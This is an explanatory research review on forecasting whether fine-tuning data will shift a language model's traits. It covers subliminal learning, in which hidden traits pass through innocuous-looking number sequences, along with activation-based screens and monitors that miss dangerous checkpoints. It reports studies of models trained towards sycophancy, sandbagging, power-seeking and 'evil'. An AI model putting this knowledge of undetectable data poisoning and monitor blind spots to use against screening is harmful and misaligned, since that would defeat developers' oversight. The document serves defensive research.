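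Language models predicted trait changes poorly when simply asked to. Seventeen leading models ranked pairs of cases correctly 48% to 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Models that forecast the effect of training on themselves scored 45%. These results are consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 86%, which was for picking a likely behaviour from a list of eight, a different task from judging whether a change will be large enough to count.

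The forecaster that reached about 80% splits the task into steps:

1. GPT-5 searches and samples the dataset, then writes a short report on any patterns that could corrupt a model.
2. A language model uses the report to score how coherently the data pushes towards each behaviour.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, turns four numbers into a probability. They are the score for the behaviour in question, the highest score for any behaviour, how often the behaviour emerged in earlier training runs, and how often the model showed it before training.

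The formula relies almost entirely on the highest score for any behaviour, so the best forecast came mostly from reading the dataset carefully to judge how bad it is overall, then adjusting that judgement based on earlier training runs.

That experience affects how accurate the probabilities are. When Chen's group gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked cases almost as well as the formula, at 78.5%, but its probabilities were much worse. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula (lower is better). The behaviour emerged in 22% of cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored 0.173, which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

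Neither study tested trait projections. Chen and colleagues note that activation-based methods can't run on proprietary models such as GPT-4.1, which made up much of their test. As the nearest substitute, they used the model's rate of misaligned answers before training, which alone ranked only 41% of cases correctly. That rate contains no information about the dataset, so the result doesn't show how a projection would perform. No study has yet directly compared projections with a good reader of the same datasets.

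The datasets from Ye and colleagues and the weights of Qwen3-1.7B are public, so a comparison is possible. Someone could extract a direction for each of the eight behaviours, compute the projection difference for every dataset, and check whether it identifies the target behaviour more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. The test would also need datasets that produce none of the behaviours, to check for false alarms.

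### What a combined screen could add

Combining two checks helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate datasets would shift a trait. A content filter catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, while a projection catches 60% and wrongly flags 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the two ways of combining them give:

| Rule | Harmful datasets caught | Harmless datasets flagged |
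|---|---|---|
| Flag if either check does | 42 of 50 | 138 of 950 |
| Flag only if both do | 18 of 50 | 5 of 950 |

The "either" rule suits a developer who has the resources to recheck 180 datasets, for example by training on a small sample of each. But if both checks miss the same 20 datasets, the rule still catches only 30 and produces more false alarms than the filter alone.

The false-fact experiment gives some evidence that projections and harm filters make different mistakes. The filters barely responded to data that the projections detected, though a fact-check might have detected it too. Keyword and semantic checks can fail completely when the data has no visible link to the trait. Wang and colleagues found that these checks predicted a 0% risk for such data.

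Activations could help most when the answer depends on the model as well as the text. Suppose a company wants to teach its model about an election held after the model was trained. The data would pass a fact-check because it is true, but the model may not distinguish a correct update that contradicts its beliefs from a falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that such updates carry the same risk as falsehoods, but they haven't tested facts from after a model's cutoff, so the size of this risk is unknown. A truthfulness probe or the model's own answers can show what the model believes, which a reader can't tell from the text.

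Chen and colleagues have come closest so far to a combined screen, by adding their forecasts to a language-model classifier. They mixed 500 harmless examples with 250 of sycophantic business advice and 250 of sandbagging (deliberately poor help with code). The classifier removed bad examples more accurately when it was given the forecast and the reasons for it. The gain came partly from sandbagging, which the classifier tended to miss without a forecast for the whole dataset, because a mediocre answer looks innocent by itself.

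The effect on trained models is less certain. The group then filtered 1,000 conversations that had passed OpenAI's moderation, taken from the public training dataset UltraChat. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models they tried gained the least misalignment with forecast-based filtering, though the plain classifier did equally well for one of them. But the results were mixed when they compared forecast-based filtering with deleting the same number of random examples. They also audited GPT-4.1 in long simulated conversations. Its misalignment rose by 0.09 with forecast-based filtering, 0.12 with the plain classifier and 0.13 with no filtering, but these differences are too small to be sure of.

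Researchers could add a projection to this system's logistic regression as a fifth number for models whose weights are available. If the regression then ranked held-out cases correctly clearly more than 80% of the time, the activations would be adding information that a careful reader of the data had missed.

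## Datasets whose text shows no sign of the trait

Subliminal learning involves data in which even a careful reader finds nothing suspicious. A model with some trait (the teacher) writes responses that have nothing to do with the trait, and a second model (the student) acquires the trait from fine-tuning on them. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and most later experiments follow their setup with number sequences:

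1. Give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it that it loves owls.
2. Ask it thousands of times to continue a short list of numbers.
3. Discard any response that contains more than numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the remaining responses, without the owl instruction.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) includes some of these responses. A Gemma 2B teacher with a preference for owls was given the numbers 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483, and it continued with the same five numbers in a different order, twice. Training on 30,000 such responses made student models favour the teacher's animal, and Llama 3.1 8B students named it almost every time.

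*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that lists of names and minerals, and summaries of news stories, can also transmit animal preferences. The summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost perfectly but did not transmit a preference for giraffes at all.

A judge that reads the text of these datasets will find little evidence of the trait. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues found that models couldn't identify the animal even when given hundreds or thousands of examples. The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, so numbers that are harmful for one model can be harmless for another. Datasets made with the same instructions can also differ in their effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the random seed for generating the numbers mattered much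 more than the seed for training on them.

A method that runs the data through the model could predict the trait change better than a reader of the text could, but only if the trait shows up in the model's activations before training.

### What the untrained model's activations contain

Hadley and Gultepe tested this directly. They made a direction for each of 55 animals by asking the model to talk about the animal, recording the activation just before the model's answer, and subtracting the average activation over all 55 animals. To create each steered teacher, they added one of these directions to the model's activations while it wrote numbers. A prompted teacher instead gets its preference from a system prompt.

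The untrained model's average activations on 512 examples from a steered teacher differed from its average activations on 512 number lists it had written itself, but the difference showed no correlation with the teacher's animal direction. It also didn't make animal words more probable, and adding it to the model didn't produce a coherent preference.

This comes close to testing the projection difference for a whole dataset, since the comparison lists are the model's own responses to the same kind of prompt. The score failed even though the researchers had the exact direction that created the bias. A developer would first have to guess that the trait was a love of cats to make a direction for it. The test covered only two fairly small models, and 512 examples might be too few to reveal a very weak signal.

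For each dataset from a steered teacher, Hadley and Gultepe calculated the average gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. In Gemma, this average gradient correlated clearly with the correct animal's direction, and adding it to the model moderately increased the preference for that animal. In Llama, the correlation was weaker and adding the gradient had no coherent effect.

To derive the projection difference, Kowal and colleagues replace the loss gradient with a difference between activations. On number sequences, this replacement loses the signal of the trait. One likely reason is that the gradient depends on how improbable each number was under the original model, and a biased teacher's influence shows up in those probabilities. The average activation mostly reflects that the text is a list of numbers.

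Another experiment helps explain why meaningful directions are of little use here. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened the transfer if the numbers carried the preference through learned associations, such as cats and their nine lives. The preference therefore seems to pass at least partly through accidental connections in the weights that teacher and student share. If so, teachers that love similar animals, such as tigers and lions, needn't write similar numbers.

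### Prompted and steered teachers

When the teacher had a system prompt instead of a steering vector, the gradient signal disappeared, and neither activations nor gradients revealed the animal in either model.

Students trained on steered data also differed from those trained on prompted data. Fine-tuning on steered data changed the student's activations in nearly the same way as the teacher's steering vector had, with a sharp peak at the layer where the vector had been added. When the teacher loved cats, the words this change made most probable were variants of "cat". Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, although their preferences had changed at least as much. Hadley and Gultepe also froze the student's weights and trained only a single vector, added at one layer. This transmitted the preference better than LoRA did on steered data but failed on prompted data.

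Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about prompted teachers. They measured how the system prompt shifts the original model's activations on the number prompts:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation just before the response, $x$ is a number prompt, and $s_{\text{trait}}$ and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ are the system prompts with and without the trait. During fine-tuning, the student's activations moved steadily towards this vector. Removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even with the system prompt in place. The gradients on prompted data also had a small component along this vector.

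Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe looked for a direction taken from text about cats, while Blank and colleagues used the shift that the cat-loving prompt causes on number prompts, and these two vectors could be quite different. This difference wouldn't explain why a freely trained vector failed on prompted data. The two groups mostly used different models, and Blank and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector doesn't account for the whole effect.

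A developer who receives a file of numbers has neither vector to forecast with. Blank and colleagues could predict which of 16 animal preferences would transfer by adding each teacher vector to the original model and measuring how strongly the model responded. The strength of the response had a correlation of 0.752 with the students' later preferences (95% interval about 0.41 to 0.91). But computing the vector requires the teacher's system prompt, which already contains the animal's name.

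Whether the trait transfers also depends on the training method. In three models, Blank and colleagues found that it transferred with LoRA and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, but not with full fine-tuning or plain gradient descent. Even with LoRA, results for the same model conflict. Llama 3.1 8B was highly susceptible to prompted teachers in Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports very little change in it under a standard recipe. A score computed from the data and the model before fine-tuning is the same for every training recipe, so it can't be accurate for all of them.

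### Adding the dataset's average activation to the model

Wang and colleagues avoid the need for a trait direction by simulating training. Their method, Manipulating Data Features, takes the activation at the last token of each of the $n$ training examples and averages them at every layer $\ell$:

$$\bar h^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

It then adds a multiple of this average to the untrained model's activations while the model answers test questions:

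$$\tilde a^{(\ell)} = a^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, \bar h^{(\ell)}$$

If the altered model names pandas as its favourite animal 26% of the time, the forecast for the fine-tuned model is also 26%. A developer still has to choose which questions to ask, but doesn't have to choose a direction in the model's activations.

Wang and colleagues tested this on four datasets that they screened to exclude any visible link to the preference. The panda dataset consists of number sequences. The other three contain short answers to ordinary requests, such as "AAB" for a request for a rhyme scheme. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target.

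| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast | Actual change | Forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 | +16.6 | +12.4 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 | +89.0 | +12.6 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | +5.8 | +7.6 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | −72.4 | +7.2 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The Reagan forecast is far too small, and the New York forecast is in the wrong direction. The actual changes range from −72 to +89 points, but the forecast changes are all between +7 and +13. On average, the forecasts miss the trained model's rate by 40.5 points. Adding 10 points to every starting rate would miss by 43, and assuming no change would miss by 46.

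New York is a special case because training on neutral data also cut the model's preference for it, from 75.8% to 0.8%. Training on the biased data left the preference at 3.4%, only 2.6 points above that control. The forecast of 83% therefore has the right direction for the effect of the hidden bias, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know how the trained model will behave. Wang and colleagues leave the cause of the drop to future work.

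The forecast depends heavily on the scaling coefficient $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the best result, which their appendix describes as the largest value at which the model stays coherent while showing the behaviour most strongly. If "best" means closest to the outcome, the developer would have to train the model before choosing $\alpha$. If it means the strongest expression, the method can hardly ever forecast a decrease, because $\alpha = 0$ is among the values tried and always gives the starting rate. The method could not then have predicted the collapse for New York.

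The same rule may explain the Reagan forecast. In a separate test with 4 to 256 examples from the Reagan dataset, the altered model named Reagan 15–19% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 18–21% at $\alpha = 2$. At $\alpha = 3$ the rate fell to between 0% and 12% as the model's text became incoherent. The size of the forecast thus depends on how far the activations can be shifted before the model stops making sense, and that limit has no obvious connection to the effect of fine-tuning on 8,747 examples for three passes.

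The direction of the Reagan effect looks real, since subtracting the average instead of adding it lowered the preference, to 4–7% at $\alpha = -1$. But four examples gave about the same forecast as 256. Averaging more examples should make a faint statistical pattern clearer, so the method probably detects something that most examples share strongly, perhaps a trace of the teacher's tone. Number sequences are less able to carry such a trace, and Hadley and Gultepe got no preference from adding their activation differences for numbers. The panda forecast is therefore surprising, though Wang and colleagues used a larger model, different tokens and every layer.

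Results on neutral data should show how often the method gives false alarms, but the published table leaves out small changes. If training changed a preference by less than a certain threshold, Wang and colleagues entered the starting rate as the result. If a forecast differed from the starting rate by less than the threshold, they counted it as unsuccessful and entered 0. All four forecasts for neutral data are 0, so they stayed below the threshold, which is a point in the method's favour. But the threshold varies between models and tasks, and the paper doesn't give its value, so a neutral dataset that moved the forecast by several points could look the same as one that didn't move it.

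The two text-based baselines, the keyword filter and the GPT-4o judge, also score 0 throughout. For Reagan, the filter searched for his name, his family and his policies, while GPT-4o, prompted with an explanation of subliminal learning, rated responses from 0 to 1 for hidden support. These zeros are partly a result of earlier filtering, in which people and language models removed anything that looked related to the targets.

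The filter's zeros are also on a different scale from the forecasts. When the filter finds nothing, the equivalent forecast is that Reagan's rate will stay at 9.4%, not drop to 0%. For New York, the equivalent forecast is 75.8%, which is also wrong, but closer to the actual 3.4% than the method's 83.0%. The method still did better than the filter on the other three targets.

Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to elicit them. Before training, 40.75% of its answers were unsafe.

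| Training data | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, with safety topics | 41.85 | 47.25 |
| Harmless instructions, without safety topics | 44.85 | 52.10 |
| Insecure code | 45.40 | 44.85 |
| Secure code | 47.85 | 45.05 |

The method correctly forecast an increase for all four datasets. It also ranked the two datasets within each pair correctly, though by only 0.2 points for code. However, it ranked both instruction datasets above both code datasets, when the code datasets had the larger effect. The rank correlation over all four is −0.6, which means little with so few datasets, but raw projections had a similar problem across subjects.

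For the data with safety topics, the sign of $\alpha$ hardly seemed to matter. Adding the average at $\alpha = 2$ gave 47.25% unsafe answers, and subtracting it at $\alpha = -2$ gave 48.00%. If both adding and subtracting the average make the model less safe, the forecast may reflect general disruption instead of anything specific to the data. The data without safety topics fit the method's assumption better: unsafe answers rose to 52.10% at $\alpha = 2$ and hardly changed at $\alpha = -2$.

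Some forecasts for other models were also too low. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the panda forecast was 23.2%, but the measured rate was 63.4%. Every example in the preference datasets was biased, and Wang and colleagues expect mixtures with normal data to be harder to forecast.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

Hu and colleagues tested mixtures with a different method, called SALVE, which searches for a system prompt that would explain the data. Suppose a teacher with prompt $s^*$ wrote the responses $y$ to the requests $x$. The average loss of the *untrained* model under any other prompt $s$ is then

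$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\right)$$

The last term measures how far the model's predictions under $s$ are from the teacher's. It is zero when $s = s^*$ and positive otherwise, so in theory the best-fitting prompt is the one that produced the data. Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so SALVE approximates the search in three steps:

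1. Use gradients to find 128 artificial token embeddings that, in place of a system prompt, make the data as probable as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns these embeddings into readable text.
3. Build the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that give the lowest loss on 256 training examples.

On number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B, SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Its closest predecessor did so in 7 of 20 runs, and seven established prompt-search methods, counting variants separately, never did. The loss was 0.516 with the default system prompt, 0.410 with the true one, and 0.437 on average with SALVE's prompts, which closed about three quarters of the gap between the default and true prompts.

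SALVE has a considerable advantage over projections because it does not require a list of traits. A developer gets a readable sentence about loving cats without having thought to test for cats. However, SALVE requires more computation because it has to optimise the embeddings and score many candidate prompts for each dataset.

In the dilution test, Hu and colleagues replaced part of each 10,000-example dataset with random numbers or with numbers from an unbiased model. The recovered prompts began to name the animal at about the proportion of biased data where the students began to prefer it. In this setting, SALVE detected the trait whenever there was enough biased data to change the student. The tests covered only four animals in one model, and the added data was also numbers. A company's data would mix many kinds of text, so the best-fitting prompt might describe the company's house style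 rather than the trait.

SALVE is less useful for forecasting the size of a change, because it also recovered the animal from data that barely affected Llama students. Those detections would be false alarms for the planned training run, but the same data did transmit the preference when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during training and testing, or trained only the model's embedding matrix. SALVE detects a trait in the data, but the training recipe determines how much of it the student learns.

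Steered teachers were harder for the search, because there may be no system prompt that exactly matches a steering vector's effect. In roughly a third of these runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but discarded it for a more generic one that fitted the data better. Hadley and Gultepe's gradient test worked on steered data but failed on prompted data. A developer who doesn't know how the teacher got its trait would want to use both methods, although the gradient test still needs candidate directions.

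Hu and colleagues also tested sycophancy and misalignment, using preference data that people might train on. From 740,000 existing response pairs, they selected the 25,000 that best matched a prompt to be sycophantic, and another 25,000 for a prompt to be evil. The selected pairs look unrelated to the traits, but training on them increased the traits in five models. For most of the models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt from which a language model could guess the trait, while random pairs almost always led to generic prompts. Some runs clearly missed the trait, such as one for Qwen2.5-7B whose prompt specified only a playful, friendly tone.

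### Detectors that need a trained student

Other methods start from a model that has already learned the trait, so they can't replace a forecast, but they show which parts of the data carry the signal.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, ranked number sequences with three gradient methods and retrained students on parts of the ranking. For a dog preference in Qwen2.5-3B, training on the top 10% of tokens ranked by the best method had the same effect as training on the whole dataset. When the method ranked whole examples instead, the top 30% were needed to match it. The method separated the data less well for elephants, and in OLMo 3 7B, ranking whole examples had a clear effect only for dogs.

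The signal seems to be in a small number of tokens spread over many examples. These include divergence tokens, where a teacher with a different favourite animal would have written a different number. Divergence tokens make up about 10% of the data, so the standard projection, which averages over a whole response, mixes each one with about nine tokens that carry little or no signal. Scoring tokens separately might help, but finding the divergence tokens requires comparing teachers with different preferences.

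Weckbecker and colleagues mention projections as an untested alternative. A developer could learn a steering vector from the dataset and then project each example onto it, without having to guess the trait. Judging by Hadley and Gultepe's results, this would be more likely to work for steered teachers than for prompted ones.

Egan and colleagues find an unknown trait by comparing several students of the same teacher. They fine-tune the base model separately on different tasks, such as number lists, code and news summaries, and record how the weights change. The skills learned vary from task to task, but the teacher's trait should appear in every update to a similar degree. They therefore favour directions in which the average change is large relative to its variance across tasks. Suppose the changes along a coding direction average 4 with a variance of 4, and those along the trait direction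 average 1 with a variance of 0.05. The ratios are 1 and 20, so the method favours the trait direction even though its average change is smaller.

Egan and colleagues used ten tasks for each animal, calculating the direction from nine students and testing it on the tenth. Removing the direction suppressed the preference without harming performance on the task. Amplifying it made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so the trait could be identified without knowing it in advance. But the method requires several training runs and several datasets known to come from one teacher, and the evidence so far covers only animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B.

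A forecast made before training has worked well in one artificial case. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) used small image classifiers, in which a student learned to recognise digits by copying some of a teacher's outputs, other than its digit predictions, on random noise. The forecast was the cosine between the student's first weight update and the teacher's own change in weights. Its Spearman correlation with how much the student learned was about 0.95. Computing it requires the teacher's weights, which a developer who buys or downloads data usually won't have.

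In language models, Madl found no screen that reliably detected any naturally occurring form of the effect before training. Sycophancy was especially hard to detect. Even when the words that express agreement or correction didn't count towards the student's training, the student acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, and four audits missed it in two model families. For traits like this, Madl recommends controlling which teachers write the training data. A record of which model produced a dataset is easy to keep, and a developer can use it to check whether the teacher and student share a base model, the condition under which most of these experiments found transfer.

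## Differences between traits and between model families

A trait score can fail even when the text plainly shows the trait, because the trait direction comes from one model and one set of prompts. A method that produces a good sycophancy direction in one model may produce a poor direction for another trait, or no direction in another model.

### Traits that standard extraction misses

Zeng and colleagues tried the recipe on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered therapy, teaching, agentic work (carrying out tasks with little supervision) and general character. A trait is natural if the model already scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and strong steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if the model scores below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. A trait is intractable if the score starts low and steering barely raises it, or if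 the recipe yields no usable direction.

The two models differed most on the group of 19 general character traits. In Qwen3-8B, 16 of them were steerable and none was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, only seven were steerable and four were intractable, and the model's refusals prevented finding a direction for the trait "evil".

The evil direction came instead from a public variant of the model that was fine-tuned to put finishing the task above honesty and consent. The variant's average evil score was 56 under the evil instruction and 4 under the opposite one. Adding this direction to the original model raised its evil score to 62 at the best layer, although in some answers the model still began refusing partway through its written reasoning.

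That result is about steering. Scoring data may not require a direction borrowed from the variant, because a model that refuses to write evil responses can still process them. A developer could run the variant's responses through the original model and average its activations. Zeng and colleagues didn't try this.

Even when the recipe yields a direction, steering along it may not work as expected. Steering gpt-oss-20b along its humour direction lowered its humour score by 27 points on average. The direction may be wrong, or steering this strongly may damage the text. A comparison with random directions of the same length would help distinguish between these explanations, but Zeng and colleagues didn't run one.

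Natural traits cause a different problem, because their scores have little room to rise. gpt-oss-20b scored 76 for optimism without steering, so no dataset can raise that trait by more than 24 points, while an evil score of 1 can rise by 99. Projections have no such limit, so two datasets with projection differences of 2 and 6 on optimism could produce almost the same shift. It helps to express the shift as a fraction of the room left, as Domingues and colleagues do. A 12-point rise is half of the room for optimism, but only about an eighth for evil.

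For many natural traits, the main concern is that fine-tuning will weaken them. All nine agentic traits, including ethical conduct, were natural in both models, and a company might want to know whether training on its sales transcripts would erode them. A negative projection on the ethical direction would be the obvious predictor of a decline in ethical conduct, but trait projections have mostly been tested on increases in unwanted traits.

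### Directions that overlap

Nghiem and colleagues extracted seven trait directions in each of four models. Four traits are desirable: honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (accepting human correction). The other three are sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The table summarises the cosine similarities between the directions. The first two numeric columns use absolute values, and the last three are averages of signed values.

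| Model | Average size | Largest size | Among the four desirable traits | Among the other three | Between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.58 | +0.37 | +0.29 | −0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 0.64 | +0.38 | +0.21 | −0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.66 | +0.38 | +0.37 | −0.45 |

Two random directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so these directions overlap a lot. Gemma's directions overlap most and Qwen's least. Part of the overlap may come from the wording of the instructions. For example, one instruction meant to suppress power-seeking describes the model as "fully corrigible", the trait that the corrigibility direction should measure.

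Overlap between trait directions can make one dataset score highly on several traits. In a simple example where activations have three numbers, the directions are (1, 0, 0) for power-seeking, (0.4, 0.92, 0) for sycophancy and (−0.4, 0, 0.92) for harmlessness. Dataset C differs from the model's own answers only along the power-seeking direction.

| | Activation difference | Power-seeking | Sycophancy | Harmlessness |
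|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset C | (2, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Dataset D | (0, 0.87, 0) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

C appears to be power-seeking, sycophantic and harmful, though it has only one distinctive feature. C and D have the same sycophancy score for completely different reasons, so a developer who tested only for sycophancy couldn't tell them apart.

The overlap can be removed with some algebra. Put the scores in a list $s$ and the cosines between the directions in a matrix $G$. The amounts $c$ of each direction that best reproduce the dataset's activation difference then satisfy

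$$s = Gc, \qquad c = G^{-1}s$$

For dataset C, the correction gives scores of 2 for power-seeking and 0 for the other traits. But it also increases the random error in each score, by about a third for two directions with a cosine of 0.66, the largest in Gemma.

The corrected scores may not predict trait changes better than the original ones. If power-seeking and sycophancy are linked in the model, training on C may increase both, and the original sycophancy score of 0.8 would be a useful warning. Nghiem and colleagues found that traits tend to change together during fine-tuning. One weighted combination of the seven traits accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how far models drifted, and 56.9% after the researchers removed the overlap between directions. High scores on five related traits are therefore closer to one independent warning than to five.

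### Traits nobody thought to test

Trait directions overlap, so a monitor with an incomplete list of traits may still detect an unlisted one through a related direction. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used all seven traits and 2.8% when it used honesty alone.

However, this protection is unreliable. A monitor that tracked harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including all of those from Llama. Replacing power-seeking with honesty reduced the misses to seven. The researchers had chosen the first set because it had the best worst-case result of any three-trait set on the calibration datasets, so it would have seemed a cautious choice.

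The most useful traits also vary between models. In Mistral, removing honesty hurt the monitor more than removing any other trait, but honesty ranked sixth of seven in both Llama and Qwen. The models' trait rankings were almost unrelated, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.04, so a developer can't assume that a short list of traits that worked for Llama will work for Qwen. These tests used the activations of models already in training, and choosing traits from the data alone is probably harder.

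A broad list of traits helps only if the traits are relevant. Seven style directions, such as formality and warmth, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, only slightly fewer than the 43.9% missed by seven random directions.

### Layers and prompt wording

Zeng and colleagues audited two models and found that the best layer for steering was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Nghiem and colleagues compared layers for monitoring and found that nearby layers worked about equally well in Llama and Gemma, but that choosing a different layer made the monitor clearly worse in Mistral and Qwen. In Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 16 was better for monitoring than layer 14, even though layer 14 had a slightly higher steering score. The difference in steering scores was small enough to be noise.

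Training a layer can have a substantial effect even if steering at that layer is weak. Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering Qwen2.5-14B produced the most unsafe answers at middle layers and few at early ones. Yet fine-tuning only three early layers on unsafe advice spread the behaviour to other subjects more readily than fine-tuning only three late layers. A projection at a middle layer gives the same number in both cases.

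The wording of the instructions also affects the score. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 of their instructions. The directions from the paraphrased instructions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the original ones, but only 0.65 for power-seeking in Qwen. The monitor still ranked checkpoints almost as well, but at the same alarm threshold it missed 8.8% of the dangerous ones instead of 1.8%. A developer who rewrites the prompts should therefore set the threshold again, even if the ranking looks fine.

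### When directions form and whether they last

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 saved copies of OLMo-3-7B made during pre-training. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may have formed even earlier, but the extraction method only works once the model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different speeds. Steering towards evil reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour still had little effect at the end of pre-training.

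Directions from pre-training still steered the model after each later stage (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning). Supervised fine-tuning weakened only their effect on impoliteness. Preference training caused most of the weakening for evil and sycophancy.

The results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, except for the evil trait. Evil directions taken from Apertus before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished model, though early directions for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly still worked. A direction that still works after post-training in one model family may therefore not work in another, even for the same trait.

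A direction can also pass a steering test when it is only loosely aligned with the final one. The earliest OLMo directions include some whose cosine with the final direction is about 0.3. If a developer adds one of these with a strength of 10, the activations move about 3 units along the final direction and 9.5 units perpendicular to it. The 3 units may be enough to change the answers, and the developer can increase the strength if they aren't.

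When scoring data, multiplying the score by a constant doesn't help, because the score from the early direction also reflects whatever the dataset contains in those other directions. If datasets varied equally in every direction, scores from the early and final directions would correlate at 0.3, so one would account for 9% of the variation in the other.

What the directions represent also changed, so two directions with the same name can stand for somewhat different behaviour. Sadism became more common early in pre-training among the evil responses that the recipe collected from OLMo, and failing to address a problem directly became less common among the sycophantic ones.

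The safest choice for a developer is to extract the direction from the exact model they will fine-tune. A direction from a late base model may be good enough, since Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusions about sycophancy whether they used directions from base or finished models.

Even with the right direction, an alarm threshold set on some models may not work on others. Nghiem and colleagues set theirs using models that were well behaved before training. Their monitor failed when a model was already misaligned at the start of training, and recalibrating the monitor didn't restore comparable accuracy.

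The training method can also change the result. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which LoRA training on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model towards a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning on the same data moved it slightly away from that persona. Nghiem and colleagues found no such reversal in their smaller models. For every run that became dangerous, the drift under the two methods had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91. Their comparison didn't include insecure code, so both results may be right.

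### Using one model's score for another

A developer who scores the data with a small model can't apply the raw numbers to a very large one, because the typical size of activations varied about 80-fold among the models that Nghiem and colleagues studied. The directions also can't be reused unchanged, since different models arrange their activations differently and often have different numbers of dimensions.

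*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits linear maps between the activations of two models. Suppose $M$ and the offset $b$ turn model B's activations $h_B$ into model A's, and $w$ is a trait direction in A. The score of a text in B is then

$$w^\top(Mh_B + b) = (M^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top b$$

The right direction for scoring in B is therefore $M^\top w$. The last term is constant, so it cancels in a projection difference. A steering vector, however, needs a separate map from A to B.

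These two rules can give different directions. For example, if the first number in A is always twice the first number in B, and the second numbers are equal, the direction (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) in B for scoring but (0.5, 1) for steering. The cosine between these two directions is 0.8. The rules agree only in special cases, such as when one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's. A direction that steers well after a transfer might be wrong for scoring data.

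*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) moves steering vectors from a small model to a larger one in the same family. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) reconstructs directions in a model from a different family, using both models' activations on a shared set of texts. This method needs no examples of the trait from the new model, which could help when that model refuses to produce them. However, both methods transfer the direction itself, which is easier than showing that a dataset's score in one model predicts a trait shift in another.

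Blank and colleagues give a reason to expect predictions to lose some accuracy across models. They had two models write text while showing each of ten animal and emotion traits, then measured how much each model's steering vector for the trait helped it predict the text. The vectors helped most reliably when the same model had written the text, so some of the information in a model's text seems to be readable mainly by that model.

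Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the relationship between trait drift and misalignment holds in other models. They set up their monitor on the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and applied it to two models with 14 billion. It caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4, with a false alarm rate of 7.4%, but missed every one in Qwen 2.5 14B. The original four included a smaller Qwen 2.5 model and no Phi model, so belonging to the same family evidently does not ensure that the monitor transfers. A simpler linear version missed 34.5% of the dangerous checkpoints in Qwen 14B, and recalibrating the monitor on that model's own training runs reduced the misses to 16.4%.

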